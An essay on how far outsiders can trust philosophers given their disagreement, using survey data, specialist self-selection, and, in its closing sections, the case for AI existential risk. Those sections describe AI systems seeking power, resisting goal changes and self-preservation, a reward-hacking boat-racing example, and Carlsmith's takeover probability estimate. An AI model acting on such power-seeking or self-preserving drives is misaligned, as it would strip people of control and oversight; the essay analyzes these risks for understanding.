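David Bourget and David Chalmers have surveyed philosophers' opinions twice, in 2009 and 2020. For the second survey, described in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), they emailed 7,685 academic philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. Each respondent answered 40 main questions and at least ten of 60 additional ones, and 925 people answered all 100. Respondents could accept an answer, lean toward it, combine answers, or write in their own. The table counts everyone who accepted or leaned toward an answer.

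| Question | Most popular answer | Main rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a world outside our minds that we can know about? | Yes (non-skeptical realism), 79.5% | The world depends on minds, 6.6%; we can't know, 5.4% |
| Is there a God? | No, 66.9% | Yes, 18.9% |
| Are there objective moral truths? | Yes, 62.1% | No, 26.1% |
| Do we have free will? | Yes, and determinism would not rule it out, 59.2% | Yes, but determinism would rule it out, 18.8%; no, 11.2% |
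| Is the mind physical? | Yes (physicalism), 51.9% | No, 32.1% |
| What is ethics fundamentally about? | Good character (virtue ethics), 37.0% | Duties (deontology), 32.1%; results (consequentialism), 30.6% |
| What should you do in Newcomb's problem? | Take both boxes, 39.0% | Take one box, 31.2% |

In Newcomb's problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor who is almost never wrong has already put $1 million in the closed box if they predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if they predicted you would take both. The contents can't change now, so taking both boxes will get you $1,000 more than taking only the closed one, yet people who take only the closed box nearly always leave with the million.

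The people who replied to the survey may differ from those who didn't. Bourget and Chalmers corrected for gender and field of research, which changed few results by more than three percentage points, but they couldn't correct for differences they didn't know about.

The order of the questions explains little of the disagreement. The two researchers made 9,900 comparisons to check whether the answers to one question depended on whether it came before or after another. Only two showed a very strong effect, and chance would produce about one. The clearer of the two involved the trolley cases, where the share of philosophers willing to divert the trolley changed by about 12 percentage points depending on the order. Order effects as large as those Schwitzgebel and Cushman found may therefore be unusual, and most of these splits probably reflect settled differences of opinion.

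Opinions also changed little between the surveys. Bourget and Chalmers measured the "swing" toward each answer, which is how much more support it gained than the average answer to the same question. Among people who took both surveys, most swings were under two points, and on Newcomb's problem there was practically none. The researchers think this tends to confirm the common impression that philosophers seldom change their minds, but it is only weak evidence, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If ten philosophers stop favoring taking both boxes and ten others start, the swing is zero. The small swings do show that 11 more years of argument did not bring this group much closer to agreement.

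### How many of them can be right

If the possible answers to a question exclude one another, at most one is correct. It follows that:

share of philosophers who are right ≤ share who hold the most popular answer

On Newcomb's problem, 39.0% of the philosophers surveyed favored taking both boxes, 31.2% favored taking one, and 30.2% gave various other answers. At most one of these answers is correct, so no more than 39% of the respondents were right.

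That figure is a little unfair to philosophers who declined to choose, since they may have made no mistake. Of the 752 who did choose, 418 favored taking both boxes and 334 favored taking one, so at most 56% were right. If one of the two answers is correct, a coin toss would have a 50% chance of being right.

This limit also restricts how much one philosopher's endorsement should change an outsider's belief. Suppose that philosophers who take a side are right 56% of the time, whichever side is correct. An endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.56 / 0.44, or about 1.3, which would raise a belief of 10% to about 12%. Someone who has already seen the survey results shouldn't change their belief even that much, because they learn nothing new about the boxes by hearing from one randomly chosen respondent.

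The limit is only a maximum, so up to 79.5% of respondents could be right about the external world, but the survey doesn't show that they are. The limit holds only if the answers are incompatible, and Bourget and Chalmers concede in *Editors' thoughts* that the options they offered were often neither exclusive nor exhaustive. For example, about 15% of respondents combined answers to the question about ethics, so the figures for the three theories and "other" add up to 118%. If the truth is some mixture of the theories, more philosophers could be partly right than the limit suggests. The limit applies more clearly to Newcomb's problem, because nobody can both take the open box and leave it.

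### Should an outsider stay agnostic?

Brennan, in *Scepticism about Philosophy*, considers someone who has no opinion on most philosophical questions and who wants to avoid false beliefs as much as to gain true ones. Brennan argues that this person has no good reason to pursue philosophy. Combined with the limit above, the argument runs as follows:

1. On many questions, philosophers give answers that exclude one another.
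2. The share of philosophers who are right about such a question can't exceed the share who hold the most popular answer.
3. On many of these questions, that share is below half.
4. To an outsider, the philosophers who are right look no more intelligent, informed or careful than those who are wrong.
5. So an outsider who adopts the view of a philosopher picked at random, or who studies philosophy and ends up wherever philosophers tend to end up, will probably not reach the truth about such a question.
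6. Someone who is equally concerned to avoid error should therefore suspend judgment.

The survey supports the third step for only some questions. Of the 39 main questions that asked respondents to choose between views, 16 had no answer that half the respondents supported. On the other 23, most philosophers could be right. Brennan's conclusion that pursuing philosophy will more likely than not lead to false beliefs is therefore too general, although it fits Newcomb's problem and the choice between ethical theories fairly well.

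The fourth step matters most, because an outsider who could tell which philosophers were right would have no need to pick one at random. Brennan compares philosophy to air travel in which thousands of people set out for São Paulo and only a few hundred arrive. Philosophers are worse off than these travelers, who at least find out where they have landed, because a philosopher who has reached the truth has no visibly better grounds for thinking so than colleagues who have not.

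Philosophers often reply that they can reasonably keep their views even though equally capable colleagues disagree. Brennan answers that this may help philosophers who already have views, but it gives an outsider no reason to adopt any. This seems right. In Newcomb's problem, a philosopher who favors taking both boxes may find the argument for doing so compelling and see a flaw in the argument for taking one. An outsider who has followed neither argument knows only that each side says the other's argument is flawed.

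Walker (2022) goes further and recommends disbelieving every option in many disputes with three or more rival views. If three theories exclude one another, someone who rejects all three is right about at least two. A philosopher who accepts one and rejects the others is right about all three if the accepted theory is true, but about only one if one of the others is true. If 40% of philosophers have chosen the true theory and the rest have chosen a false one, philosophers as a group are right about 1.8 of the three on average, so the person who rejects everything does better. However, that person may still not know what to do. An official who has to choose between three policies on AI can't reject all three just because each is probably not the best.

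*Unreliable Philosophy* (2012), a blog post about Brennan's paper, asks whether there is anything better than doing philosophy as well as we can, and whether "philosophy" is the right category to assess. Perhaps some groups of philosophers are reliable even though the profession isn't. Similarly, Lewis Ross, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, suggests in *Are Philosophers Absurd* that progress takes place in small research communities, which may, in a sense, have already answered many big questions. But even if one community has the right theory of ethics, an outsider still has to work out which one, so the problem in Brennan's fourth step remains.

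### Why argument has not produced agreement

Disagreement today would matter less if philosophers tended to settle their disputes eventually, since an outsider could then trust the older results. Chalmers thinks they mostly haven't. Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, argues that:

1. Philosophers have not moved toward agreement on the big questions of their field nearly as much as mathematicians and natural scientists have on theirs.
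2. If so, they have not moved toward agreement on the *truth* about these questions as much as scientists have either.

Chalmers mainly has to defend the first claim. The second could be false if scientists had agreed mostly on errors, but few people believe that. In the 2009 survey, only one of the 30 questions had an answer with over 80% support, and on 23 of them the leading answer had less than 60%. Nobody ran such surveys in 1809 or 1909, so he also compares two lists of problems. The mathematician David Hilbert posed 23 problems in 1900, and by Chalmers's count mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of them and partly solved seven more. Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy* in 1912, and philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of its problems.

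This comparison is rough, because Hilbert chose problems he hoped mathematicians would solve, while Russell was introducing beginners to questions that had lasted for centuries. Still, the difference is large. Chalmers is also not hostile to philosophy, since he thinks philosophers have made progress and says he is compulsive about giving arguments.

Chalmers first explains the disagreement by comparing philosophical arguments with mathematical proofs. A proof starts from axioms that practically all mathematicians accept, while an argument for an ambitious philosophical conclusion nearly always has a premise that opponents can reject without giving up much. For example, an atheist may argue that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would not permit pointless suffering, that there is pointless suffering, and so that no such God exists. A believer can reply that the suffering has a point we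 can't see, or that God is not all-powerful. The believer has had to refine the view, but not to give it up. Chalmers says this usually happens, and that it leads to "sophisticated disagreement".

He then considers seven deeper explanations, all of which he thinks may be partly correct:

- Questions leave philosophy once people find a way to answer them.
- Some questions have no objectively true answer.
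- Some disputes are verbal, with each side using a key word in its own sense.
- Philosophical claims are further from clear data than scientific ones.
- The profession rewards disagreement, or tolerates more of it.
- Human psychology makes philosophical truths hard for us to recognize.
- Our ancestors gained no evolutionary advantage from being good at philosophy.

These explanations have different consequences for an outsider. If a dispute is verbal, both sides may be right, and philosophers are more reliable than their disagreement suggests. If a question has no true answer, nobody can be an expert on it. If the data are too remote or human minds are badly suited to the question, even the best philosophers should be unsure, and an outsider has some reason to be suspicious of a confident one.

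### Questions that philosophers have settled

Many philosophers reply that their field seems to make no progress only because its successful parts become separate fields. Physics, psychology, economics and linguistics all grew out of philosophy, leaving it with the questions nobody yet knows how to settle. Chalmers agrees that this is part of the explanation. But the new sciences haven't always answered the old questions. Psychologists, for instance, have not settled how the mind relates to the body. The reply also gives an outsider no reason to trust philosophers' conclusions about the questions that remain. If anything, it is a reason to wait until someone develops a better method, and then listen to the people who use it.

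Other successes may be hard to see because philosophers have stopped discussing the question. The philosopher Daniel Stoljar has defended a "reasonable optimism" about progress in his field, and a 2018 post on Oxford University Press's blog gives a supporting example. In the 1960s, philosophers of history asked how one historical event could cause another if causation requires strict laws and history has none. People still ask about causes in history, but this puzzle disappeared after Donald Davidson and others developed accounts that connect causation less closely to laws.

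Philosophers resolved the puzzle by finding a way to reject one of its assumptions. This is a real achievement, but it did not establish a positive theory of causation that the whole field accepts. In the 2020 survey, the most popular theory of causation had the support of only 37% of those who answered.

In *Extensive Philosophical Agreement and Progress*, Frances argues that philosophers agree on thousands of substantial claims. Some concern reasons for or against a view, such as the claim that people who believe the mind is a non-physical substance have trouble explaining how it could move a physical body. Others are basic, such as the claim that nobody can know something false. The rest are conditional. For example, a philosopher who denies that anyone knows anything may still accept that *if* people do have knowledge, some of it doesn't depend on experience.

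Frances's estimate that over 90% of philosophers would accept his basic claims is a guess, and fewer may accept his conditional example. In the 2020 survey, 18.5% of respondents denied that any knowledge is independent of experience, and most of them presumably think that people know things. Frances also points out that agreement on a claim doesn't make it true.

Even the standard example of a settled result in philosophy is less settled than philosophers tend to assume. Chalmers, like many others, cites Gettier's refutation of the theory that knowledge is justified true belief as a case where philosophers agree, if only that a theory is false. But in the 2020 survey, 23.6% of those who answered the question about the best analysis of knowledge chose justified true belief. Some of them may have meant a theory that adds a condition to deal with Gettier's cases, but it seems unlikely that all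 did.

Despite these doubts, Frances's reply is somewhat persuasive. Philosophers who disagree about whether a theory is true often agree about what it implies and which objections it must answer. This gives outsiders a reason to trust philosophers when they describe the available positions and the problems with each, but not when they say which position is correct.

### Are the questions unrepresentative?

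Frances also thinks that the survey makes philosophers look more divided than they are, entirely because of the choice of questions. Physicists could list 30 open questions in their field and get similar rates of disagreement. Cappelen is also optimistic in *Disagreement in Philosophy* (2017).

The amount of disagreement in the survey depends partly on the choice of questions. Bourget and Chalmers looked for questions that at least half of their respondents would know about and that would work as multiple choice. Well-known philosophical questions tend to be controversial. On a less disputed question, 95.1% of respondents said that some adult humans are conscious. The results therefore don't show that philosophers disagree about 60% or 70% of everything they believe.

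But outsiders are more likely to ask philosophers about God, free will, the right way to live or the dangers of AI than about whether adult humans are conscious. Philosophers do disagree on questions like these, regardless of how the researchers chose them. An average over all philosophical claims would be a poor way to judge a philosopher's reliability on the controversial ones.

The comparison with physics has a similar weakness. Outsiders shouldn't put much trust in one physicist's view on a question that divides physicists, but they can rely on the large body of settled theory in physics. Peter van Inwagen, whom Chalmers quotes, grants that the cutting edge of particle physics looks a lot like philosophy, but adds that the cutting edge of philosophy is "pretty much the whole of it". Frances concedes that philosophers in 2015 rarely knew the answers to the questions that occupied philosophers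 in 1915, and that this is clearly not so in physics, chemistry and biology.

### Would a majority be a sign of truth?

An outsider might do better to follow the majority than to pick one philosopher. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if the members of a large group judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each is even slightly more likely than not to be right, the majority is almost certain to be right. If each of the 752 philosophers who took a side on Newcomb's problem independently had a 56% chance of being right, the majority would have about a 99.9% chance of being right.

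The survey would probably look the same if each philosopher had a 44% chance of being right, in which case the majority would almost certainly be wrong. The split doesn't show whether the majority is right or wrong, so an outsider needs some other reason to think that philosophers do better than chance.

*Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress* (Smith 2024) argues that for many questions, there is no good reason to treat agreement among philosophers as a sign of truth. People tend to judge evidence in a way that favors what they already believe. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, and each side found the study that supported its own view more convincing. Intelligence doesn't seem to protect people from this bias. If philosophers share it, many will become more confident in what they already believed, and the majority view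 may reflect only which opinion was more common at the start.

Smith mentions an observation by the philosopher G. A. Cohen that suggests how such starting points arise. Most of Cohen's fellow students at Oxford accepted a distinction between statements true purely because of their meaning and statements true partly because of how the world is. Philosophers of his generation who studied at Harvard mostly rejected it. Scientists are presumably just as biased, but Smith thinks that experiments eventually force them to give up mistaken views and that philosophers have little to correct them in the same way.

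Smith concludes that, for many questions, agreement among philosophers gives no reason to think the view they agree on is true. This goes a bit too far. A lack of proof that philosophers do better than chance doesn't show that they don't, so an outsider who is unsure could still give a large majority some weight. The argument also suggests that agreement should count for more when people with opposite starting opinions accept the same claim, because bias toward those opinions is a poor explanation of why they agree. For example, agreement between atheists and believers that an argument from suffering fails against a God of limited power is better evidence than agreement among atheists that there is no God.

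### The split over AI risk

Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers whether some future AI systems will be conscious, and 39.2% accepted the claim while 26.8% rejected it. But a machine could be dangerous without being conscious, and they didn't ask whether AI poses an existential risk. Nobody can therefore use their survey to work out how much disagreement limits philosophers' reliability on that question.

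Suppose 60% of philosophers thought AI would probably cause a catastrophe unless people took special precautions, and 40% thought it wouldn't. At most 60% of them would be right. If philosophers were equally reliable whichever answer was true, one philosopher's endorsement of an answer would have a likelihood ratio of at most 1.5, enough to raise the probability of that answer from 10% to about 14%. A single philosopher's warning or reassurance would therefore be weak evidence.

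Many people express their views on AI as probabilities, which don't exclude one another in the same way. If one philosopher puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% and another at 20%, the outcome won't prove either of them right or wrong. But if philosophers with access to the same evidence give estimates that far apart, many of those estimates must be far from what the evidence supports.

An outsider can learn more from what the two sides agree on. If philosophers who fear AI and philosophers who don't both accept that an argument depends on machines having long-term goals, their agreement is good evidence that it does, because one side has reason to want the argument to succeed and the other has reason to want it to fail. Their agreement is not evidence about whether machines will have such goals.

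## Why specialists' agreement can mislead

An outsider who sees philosophers disagree might ask only those who specialize in the question. Specialists know the arguments best, and on some questions they agree with one another far more than with their colleagues. The best-known example is the existence of God. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz, 2018) lists three surveys comparing philosophers of religion with other philosophers. In Bourget and Chalmers' 2009 survey, 72.3% of philosophers of religion accepted or leaned toward theism, the view that God exists, but only 11.6% of other philosophers did. The two later surveys found 73.1% against 23.9%, and 60.5% against 15%.

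Soon after the first survey, the blog What's Wrong with the World (2009) suggested that philosophers who have studied the arguments for God in depth understand them best, and that most of them find the arguments successful. The writer expected atheists to reply that people who already believed in God had entered the field in large numbers. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*, an online essay about the 2020 survey, also treats philosophers of religion as the relevant experts and reports that 69.5% of them were theists. Among all respondents that year, the figure was 18.9%.

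### Entering, studying and leaving

The range of opinion in a specialty depends on who enters it, what study does to their views, and who leaves. To see how much entry can do by itself, let *p* be the share of believers in the wider field, *a* the proportion of believers who enter the specialty, and *b* the proportion of everyone else who enters it. If nobody changes their mind and nobody leaves, then:

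share of believers among specialists = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

Suppose there are 2,000 philosophers and 15% of them, or 300, believe in God. If 10% of the believers and 1% of the others specialize in philosophy of religion, the specialty has 30 believers and 17 others. Believers then make up 64% of the specialists, even though studying the arguments changed no one's mind.

Learning could produce the same figure. If believers and others entered the specialty at equal rates, 15% of new specialists would believe in God, and about 57% of the rest would have to become believers through study, with no believer losing faith. Departures could also change the figure. If seven of the 17 nonbelievers in the first example lost interest and moved to another specialty, believers would make up 75% of those who remained. A survey of current specialists can't show which of these happened.

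An outsider needs to know why most of the specialists are theists. If good arguments persuade specialists, a theist majority among them is more likely if God exists than if God doesn't. If the majority exists only because believers find the subject more interesting, it would be just as large whether or not God exists, so it gives no further evidence to an outsider who already knows what the wider profession thinks.

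The formula is simpler in terms of odds:

odds among specialists = odds in the wider field × a / b

We can calculate from the surveys the value of *a*/*b* that would explain each gap without any learning or leaving. For Newcomb's problem, the specialists are decision theorists, who study rational choice, and the table's figures leave out people who didn't choose an option. The comparison group is nonspecialists in 2009 and all respondents in 2020.

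| View and year | Specialists | Comparison group | Ratio of entry rates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| God exists, 2009 | 72.3% | 11.6% | 20 |
| God exists, 2020 | 69.5% | 18.9% | 10 |
| Take both boxes, 2009 | 70.4% | 59.1% | 1.6 |
| Take both boxes, 2020 | 78% | 56% | 2.8 |

A ratio of 10 or 20 is large but not absurd. De Cruz compares the philosophy of religion to the philosophy of sport, which people who enjoy sports are more likely to find relevant. Few people who think God is a fiction will want to spend a career on whether God can foresee free choices.

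### Decision theorists and Newcomb's problem

Prior conviction seems less likely to have led decision theorists to their field. Hardly anyone grows up with a view about Newcomb's problem, and no college requires its staff to hold a particular one. Most people presumably form an opinion after they start studying philosophy, so learning is a more natural explanation for the view that one should take both boxes than it is for theism.

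Even so, what decision theorists learn may not be true. They may adopt the view their teachers present as standard, as the Warsaw philosophy students seem to have done with Gettier's case. Selection could also contribute, since someone who thinks it is silly to walk away from a near-certain million may dislike the theories that recommend it and choose another specialty. Selection would explain the whole gap in 2020 if two-boxers were only about three times as likely as one-boxers to enter the field. The gap in 2009 may have been due to chance, since only 31 decision theorists took part.

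*What Do Philosophers Believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers 2014) found that specialists' and nonspecialists' answers in 2009 differed by 66 percentage points on God, compared with an average of about 9 points. The gap in aesthetics falls in between. Among philosophers who chose a side, 46% of nonspecialists said that aesthetic value is subjective, but only 26% of specialists did. Specialists may have learned that beauty is more than a matter of taste, or people who think it is only a matter of taste may see little to study. Bourget and Chalmers conclude that specialist opinion exists in philosophy, "whether or not specialists are more likely to be right."

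### How philosophers of religion changed their minds

De Cruz asked philosophers of religion why they had chosen their subject and whether their religious beliefs had changed. She recruited them through a mailing list and philosophy blogs, and analyzed answers from 139 people, including graduate students. Of these, 85 were theists, including 80 Christians. When explaining why they entered the field, 43.9% cited their religious upbringing or identity. Only ten people, all Christians, mentioned wanting to defend or spread their faith.

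Seventeen respondents had gone from belief to nonbelief and 13 had gone the other way, so changes of mind slightly reduced the number of believers. Most of the believers already believed when they began studying, so study didn't create the theist majority.

This doesn't show that the arguments for God are unpersuasive. Of the 85 theists, 11 had once been atheists or agnostics, while 12 of the 33 atheists and agnostics had once been believers. If everyone else ended up on the side where they began, 86 people started as believers and 32 as nonbelievers. About 14% of the believers switched, compared with 34% of the nonbelievers. The numbers of converts in each direction were similar only because so many more people started out believing.

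These rates give a theist only limited support for arguing that the arguments for God are more persuasive. The numbers are small, and nonbelievers who choose philosophy of religion are probably more open to religion than other nonbelievers. Many who lost their faith did so as undergraduates, before they specialized. The survey also missed anyone who stopped believing and then left the field.

De Cruz doesn't think that self-selection gives philosophers of religion a compelling reason to revise their views. Realizing that their upbringing drew them to the subject doesn't show Christians a flaw in their arguments. This seems right for the philosophers, who can check the arguments themselves. An outsider who only counts how many specialists hold each view can't do that, and should give the count much less weight because of self-selection.

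### Bias after entry

Draper and Nichols (2013), in *Diagnosing Bias in Philosophy of Religion*, describe what philosophers of religion can lose by changing their minds. One who stops believing in God may lose a post at a religious college and endanger a marriage built on shared faith, while a metaphysician who abandons a theory of how objects persist through time risks neither. About 30% of De Cruz's respondents worked at faith-based institutions, although some of these were religious mainly in name. Such consequences could drive former believers out of the field or discourage people from changing their minds.

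Draper and Nichols think unconscious bias and group loyalty have made philosophy of religion too partisan. They cite a 2006 experiment by Taber and Lodge, in which people read arguments about gun control and affirmative action. The participants who knew most about politics chose to read arguments for their own side 70 to 75% of the time. Among strong supporters of affirmative action, the most knowledgeable became more convinced of its value after reading arguments against it. Philosophers of religion know a great deal about their subject, so they may be more prone to this bias than their colleagues.

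McNabb told De Cruz in an interview that Draper and Nichols provide little evidence for these charges. He has a point, since most of the experiments they cite didn't test philosophers, and they say they don't try to prove that the field is too partisan. De Cruz mentions more direct evidence. Theist philosophers rate arguments for God's existence more highly than others do, and atheists do the same for arguments against it. But this could simply mean that philosophers base their beliefs on the arguments they find strongest.

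Draper and Nichols also stress that their diagnosis doesn't show which religious views are true. Dormandy (2018), in *Resolving Religious Disagreements*, adds that some biases are reliable, since people can be biased in favor of something true. But outsiders can't tell which bias is reliable without knowing which side is right, as with extraverts and introverts on free will.

Selection may also have shaped the atheist majority in the wider profession. According to *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*, religious students who see philosophy as hostile to their beliefs may avoid it, and the secular philosophers who remain then design the courses for the next students. The essay gives no figures for this. But anyone who discounts specialists' theism because of who enters the specialty should also consider who enters philosophy.

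### Specialists in AI risk

Similar forces probably affect the people who study the dangers of AI. Someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe has a strong reason to work on preventing one, while people who find the arguments weak will rarely want to spend a career on them.

The entry formula suggests how large the effect could be. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40% of AI researchers in a large earlier survey put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%. If these researchers were ten times as likely as their colleagues to move into AI safety, they would make up about 87% of safety researchers, even if nothing learned in the field changed anyone's mind.

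Field also emailed his own survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). "AGI" here means AI that does science better than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
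| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from a single Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey. Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply, and that breakthroughs in AI can change experts' views quickly. These averages are a rough guide at best, but the gap between safety researchers and the rest is what one would expect from selection.

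Respondents who knew the ideas of AI safety were also more worried. One such idea is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Another is scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others.

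Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with it. This resembles the blog's argument about theism and faces the same objection, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that the risks are overstated was also fairly weak, at −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Since the most worried respondents knew slightly less about the technical side of machine learning, a skeptic could argue that they might worry less if they knew more about it.

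One part of the survey did test learning directly. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts, then asked for their views again. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Because participants didn't choose their text, differences in prior conviction couldn't systematically favor any one text.

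Concern rose slightly after the readings, but by too little to rule out chance, and no text clearly raised it more than the others. This counts against the idea that skeptics would change their minds if only they heard the basic argument. It is weaker evidence about serious study, because the readings took under five minutes. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

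### How skeptics are selected

People who build AI have also chosen their work. Someone who expects AI to end in disaster may turn down a job developing it, and those who accept have a salary and a reputation at stake. Suppose worried researchers are half as likely as their colleagues to go into industry. If 40% of the wider field is worried, only 25% of industry researchers will be. The same population could then produce a safety field that is 87% worried and an industry that is 25% worried, even if neither group knows anything the other doesn't.

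The real effect on industry may be smaller. Field's survey had fewer than 20 industry respondents, and they were only slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated.

Philosophers who publish criticisms of the case for AI risk are also an unusual group, because most people who find an argument weak ignore it rather than write a reply. Papers that defend the argument could therefore outnumber papers that attack it even if most philosophers who looked at it were unconvinced. The critics who publish may also be more confident than those who don't. Unpublished rejections are poor evidence too, since someone who rejected the argument after an afternoon's reading may have missed its best version.

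### Evidence that would separate selection from learning

Another survey of current specialists would do little to settle how far their agreement reflects what they have learned. Three other kinds of data would help more:

- Views before entry. Researchers could question new graduate students and fellows before they begin work on AI risk, and again several years later. If the newcomers are already as worried as the veterans, the veterans' agreement owes little to study.
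- Views of people assigned to study the question. Researchers could recruit people with a range of opinions, choose some by lottery, and pay them to spend months on the arguments from both sides. If skeptics and worried people both moved toward the same answer, selection couldn't explain it, although a slanted reading list could.
- Views of people who leave. If many former specialists left because they stopped believing the arguments, surveys of those who stayed exaggerate how convincing the arguments are. If people left mainly for better pay, their departure matters less, provided that worried and unworried people left at similar rates.

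Without such data, an outsider can still look for philosophers who changed their minds, such as one who set out to refute the case for AI risk and ended up accepting it, or one who gave up a career in AI safety after deciding that the case fails. Both moved against a prior conviction. But each side is likely to publicize its own converts, so an outsider would need to know how many people started on each side as well as how many switched, as with De Cruz's philosophers of religion.

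## What philosophers contributed to the case for AI existential risk

Outsiders can examine the argument that convinces specialists in AI risk, even if nobody can tell whether those specialists became concerned through their work or were already concerned when they began it. Mathematicians and computer scientists had several of the argument's main ideas first, although people often credit it to philosophers. Philosophers mostly named these ideas, generalized them and combined them.

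### Where the ideas came from

In a 1951 lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing said that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1960, another mathematician, Norbert Wiener, described what is now called the alignment problem. He warned that anyone who starts a machine they can't easily interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

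The statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. As Chalmers (2010) explains it in *The Singularity*, a machine more intelligent than people will be better than people at designing machines. It could therefore design a machine more intelligent than itself, which could do the same. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect and improve themselves, guard their goals against change, and acquire resources.

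Eliezer Yudkowsky developed much of the argument outside academic philosophy, in essays and online documents. Chalmers referred readers to *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length web document from Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, for a much deeper discussion than his own of how to give machines the right values. He also said that academics had largely ignored the intelligence explosion, and that most discussion of it had taken place on internet forums, in popular books and at the institute's workshops.

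Only a few philosophers were involved early on. John Leslie listed intelligent machines among the possible causes of human extinction in a 1996 book. Nick Bostrom wrote in 2003 about a superintelligent machine whose only goal is making paperclips. In 2012 he named two of the argument's main premises, the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) combined them with Good's intelligence explosion, and Thorstad calls the result the "Bostrom-Yudkowsky argument" in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Toby Ord compared AI with other threats to humanity's future in *The Precipice* (2020), and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI within a century at about one in ten.

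Naming and generalizing an idea can make it easier to criticize. Omohundro had described what certain machines would tend to do. Bostrom turned this into a general claim that other philosophers could try to prove or refute: the same means would be useful for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. Chalmers set out the argument for an intelligence explosion in numbered premises for a similar reason, to show what opponents have to deny. He thought the most likely obstacle to an explosion was a lack of motivation, because people or machines might choose not to build more intelligent successors.

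### The main argument and its premises

The argument runs roughly as follows:

| Premise | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Orthogonality: almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal | Conceptual |
| Difficulty of specifying goals: people will struggle to give powerful AI systems the goals they intend, and will use some systems that have other goals | Empirical |
| Instrumental convergence: agents with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation | Partly conceptual, partly empirical |
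| Decisive capability: some of these systems will be able to take power from humanity permanently | Empirical |
| Losing power in this way would destroy most of the value that humanity's future could have had | Mainly moral |

If all five are true, misaligned AI could well cause an existential catastrophe.

The dispute over orthogonality is an old one. David Hume thought that a perfectly rational agent could have any values, while Immanuel Kant thought that a fully rational agent would be moral. Chalmers pointed out that if Kant was right and intelligence goes along with rationality, an intelligence explosion could bring a "morality explosion." He leaned toward Hume but wasn't certain.

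The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible in principle. Carlsmith (2021) notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that high intelligence could still tend to go with particular goals in practice. The argument therefore needs the premise about specifying goals to show that dangerous goals are likely.

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe two ways in which training could produce the wrong goals. Developers might reward the wrong thing. For example, a system rewarded for points in a boat-racing game learned to steer in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race. A system might also learn a goal that matches the intended one only in the situations it met during training.

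Instrumental convergence is partly conceptual because we can often work out what would help an agent without observing the agent. A system whose only goal was to prove theorems could use money to pay for computers that search for proofs. Whether it would try to get money depends on its circumstances, including how hard money would be to get and what else it could do with the time.

AI could also gain decisive power in several ways. A single system might be far more capable than any person. Bales and colleagues add that a huge number of less capable systems could cooperate, or that people could hand over power voluntarily, for example by letting AI control military drones.

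The moral premise seems obvious if everyone dies, but it is less obvious if people survive under machine rule, since someone might expect the machines to build a better civilization than ours.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, made the argument more precise and assigned probabilities to its premises. His version concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. These systems, labelled "strategic systems" in the table, also make plans and understand how having power over people would affect what they can do. All the premises concern the period up to 2070, and each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

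| Premise | Kind | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| People will be able to build strategic systems at a feasible cost | Empirical | 65% | 65% |
| They will have strong incentives to do so | Empirical | 80% | 52% |
| It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | Empirical | 40% | 20.8% |
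| Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | Empirical | 65% | 13.5% |
| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | Empirical | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power will be an existential catastrophe | Mainly moral | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith therefore put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

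The moral premise lowers the result only from 5.4% to 5.1%. Nearly all the doubt is about technology, business and politics, where philosophers have no obvious advantage. Carlsmith mostly contributed a way to separate these questions, so that a reader who disagrees with one answer can change it and see how the result changes. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) used claims closely related to his premises and added a precondition he didn't list separately, that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

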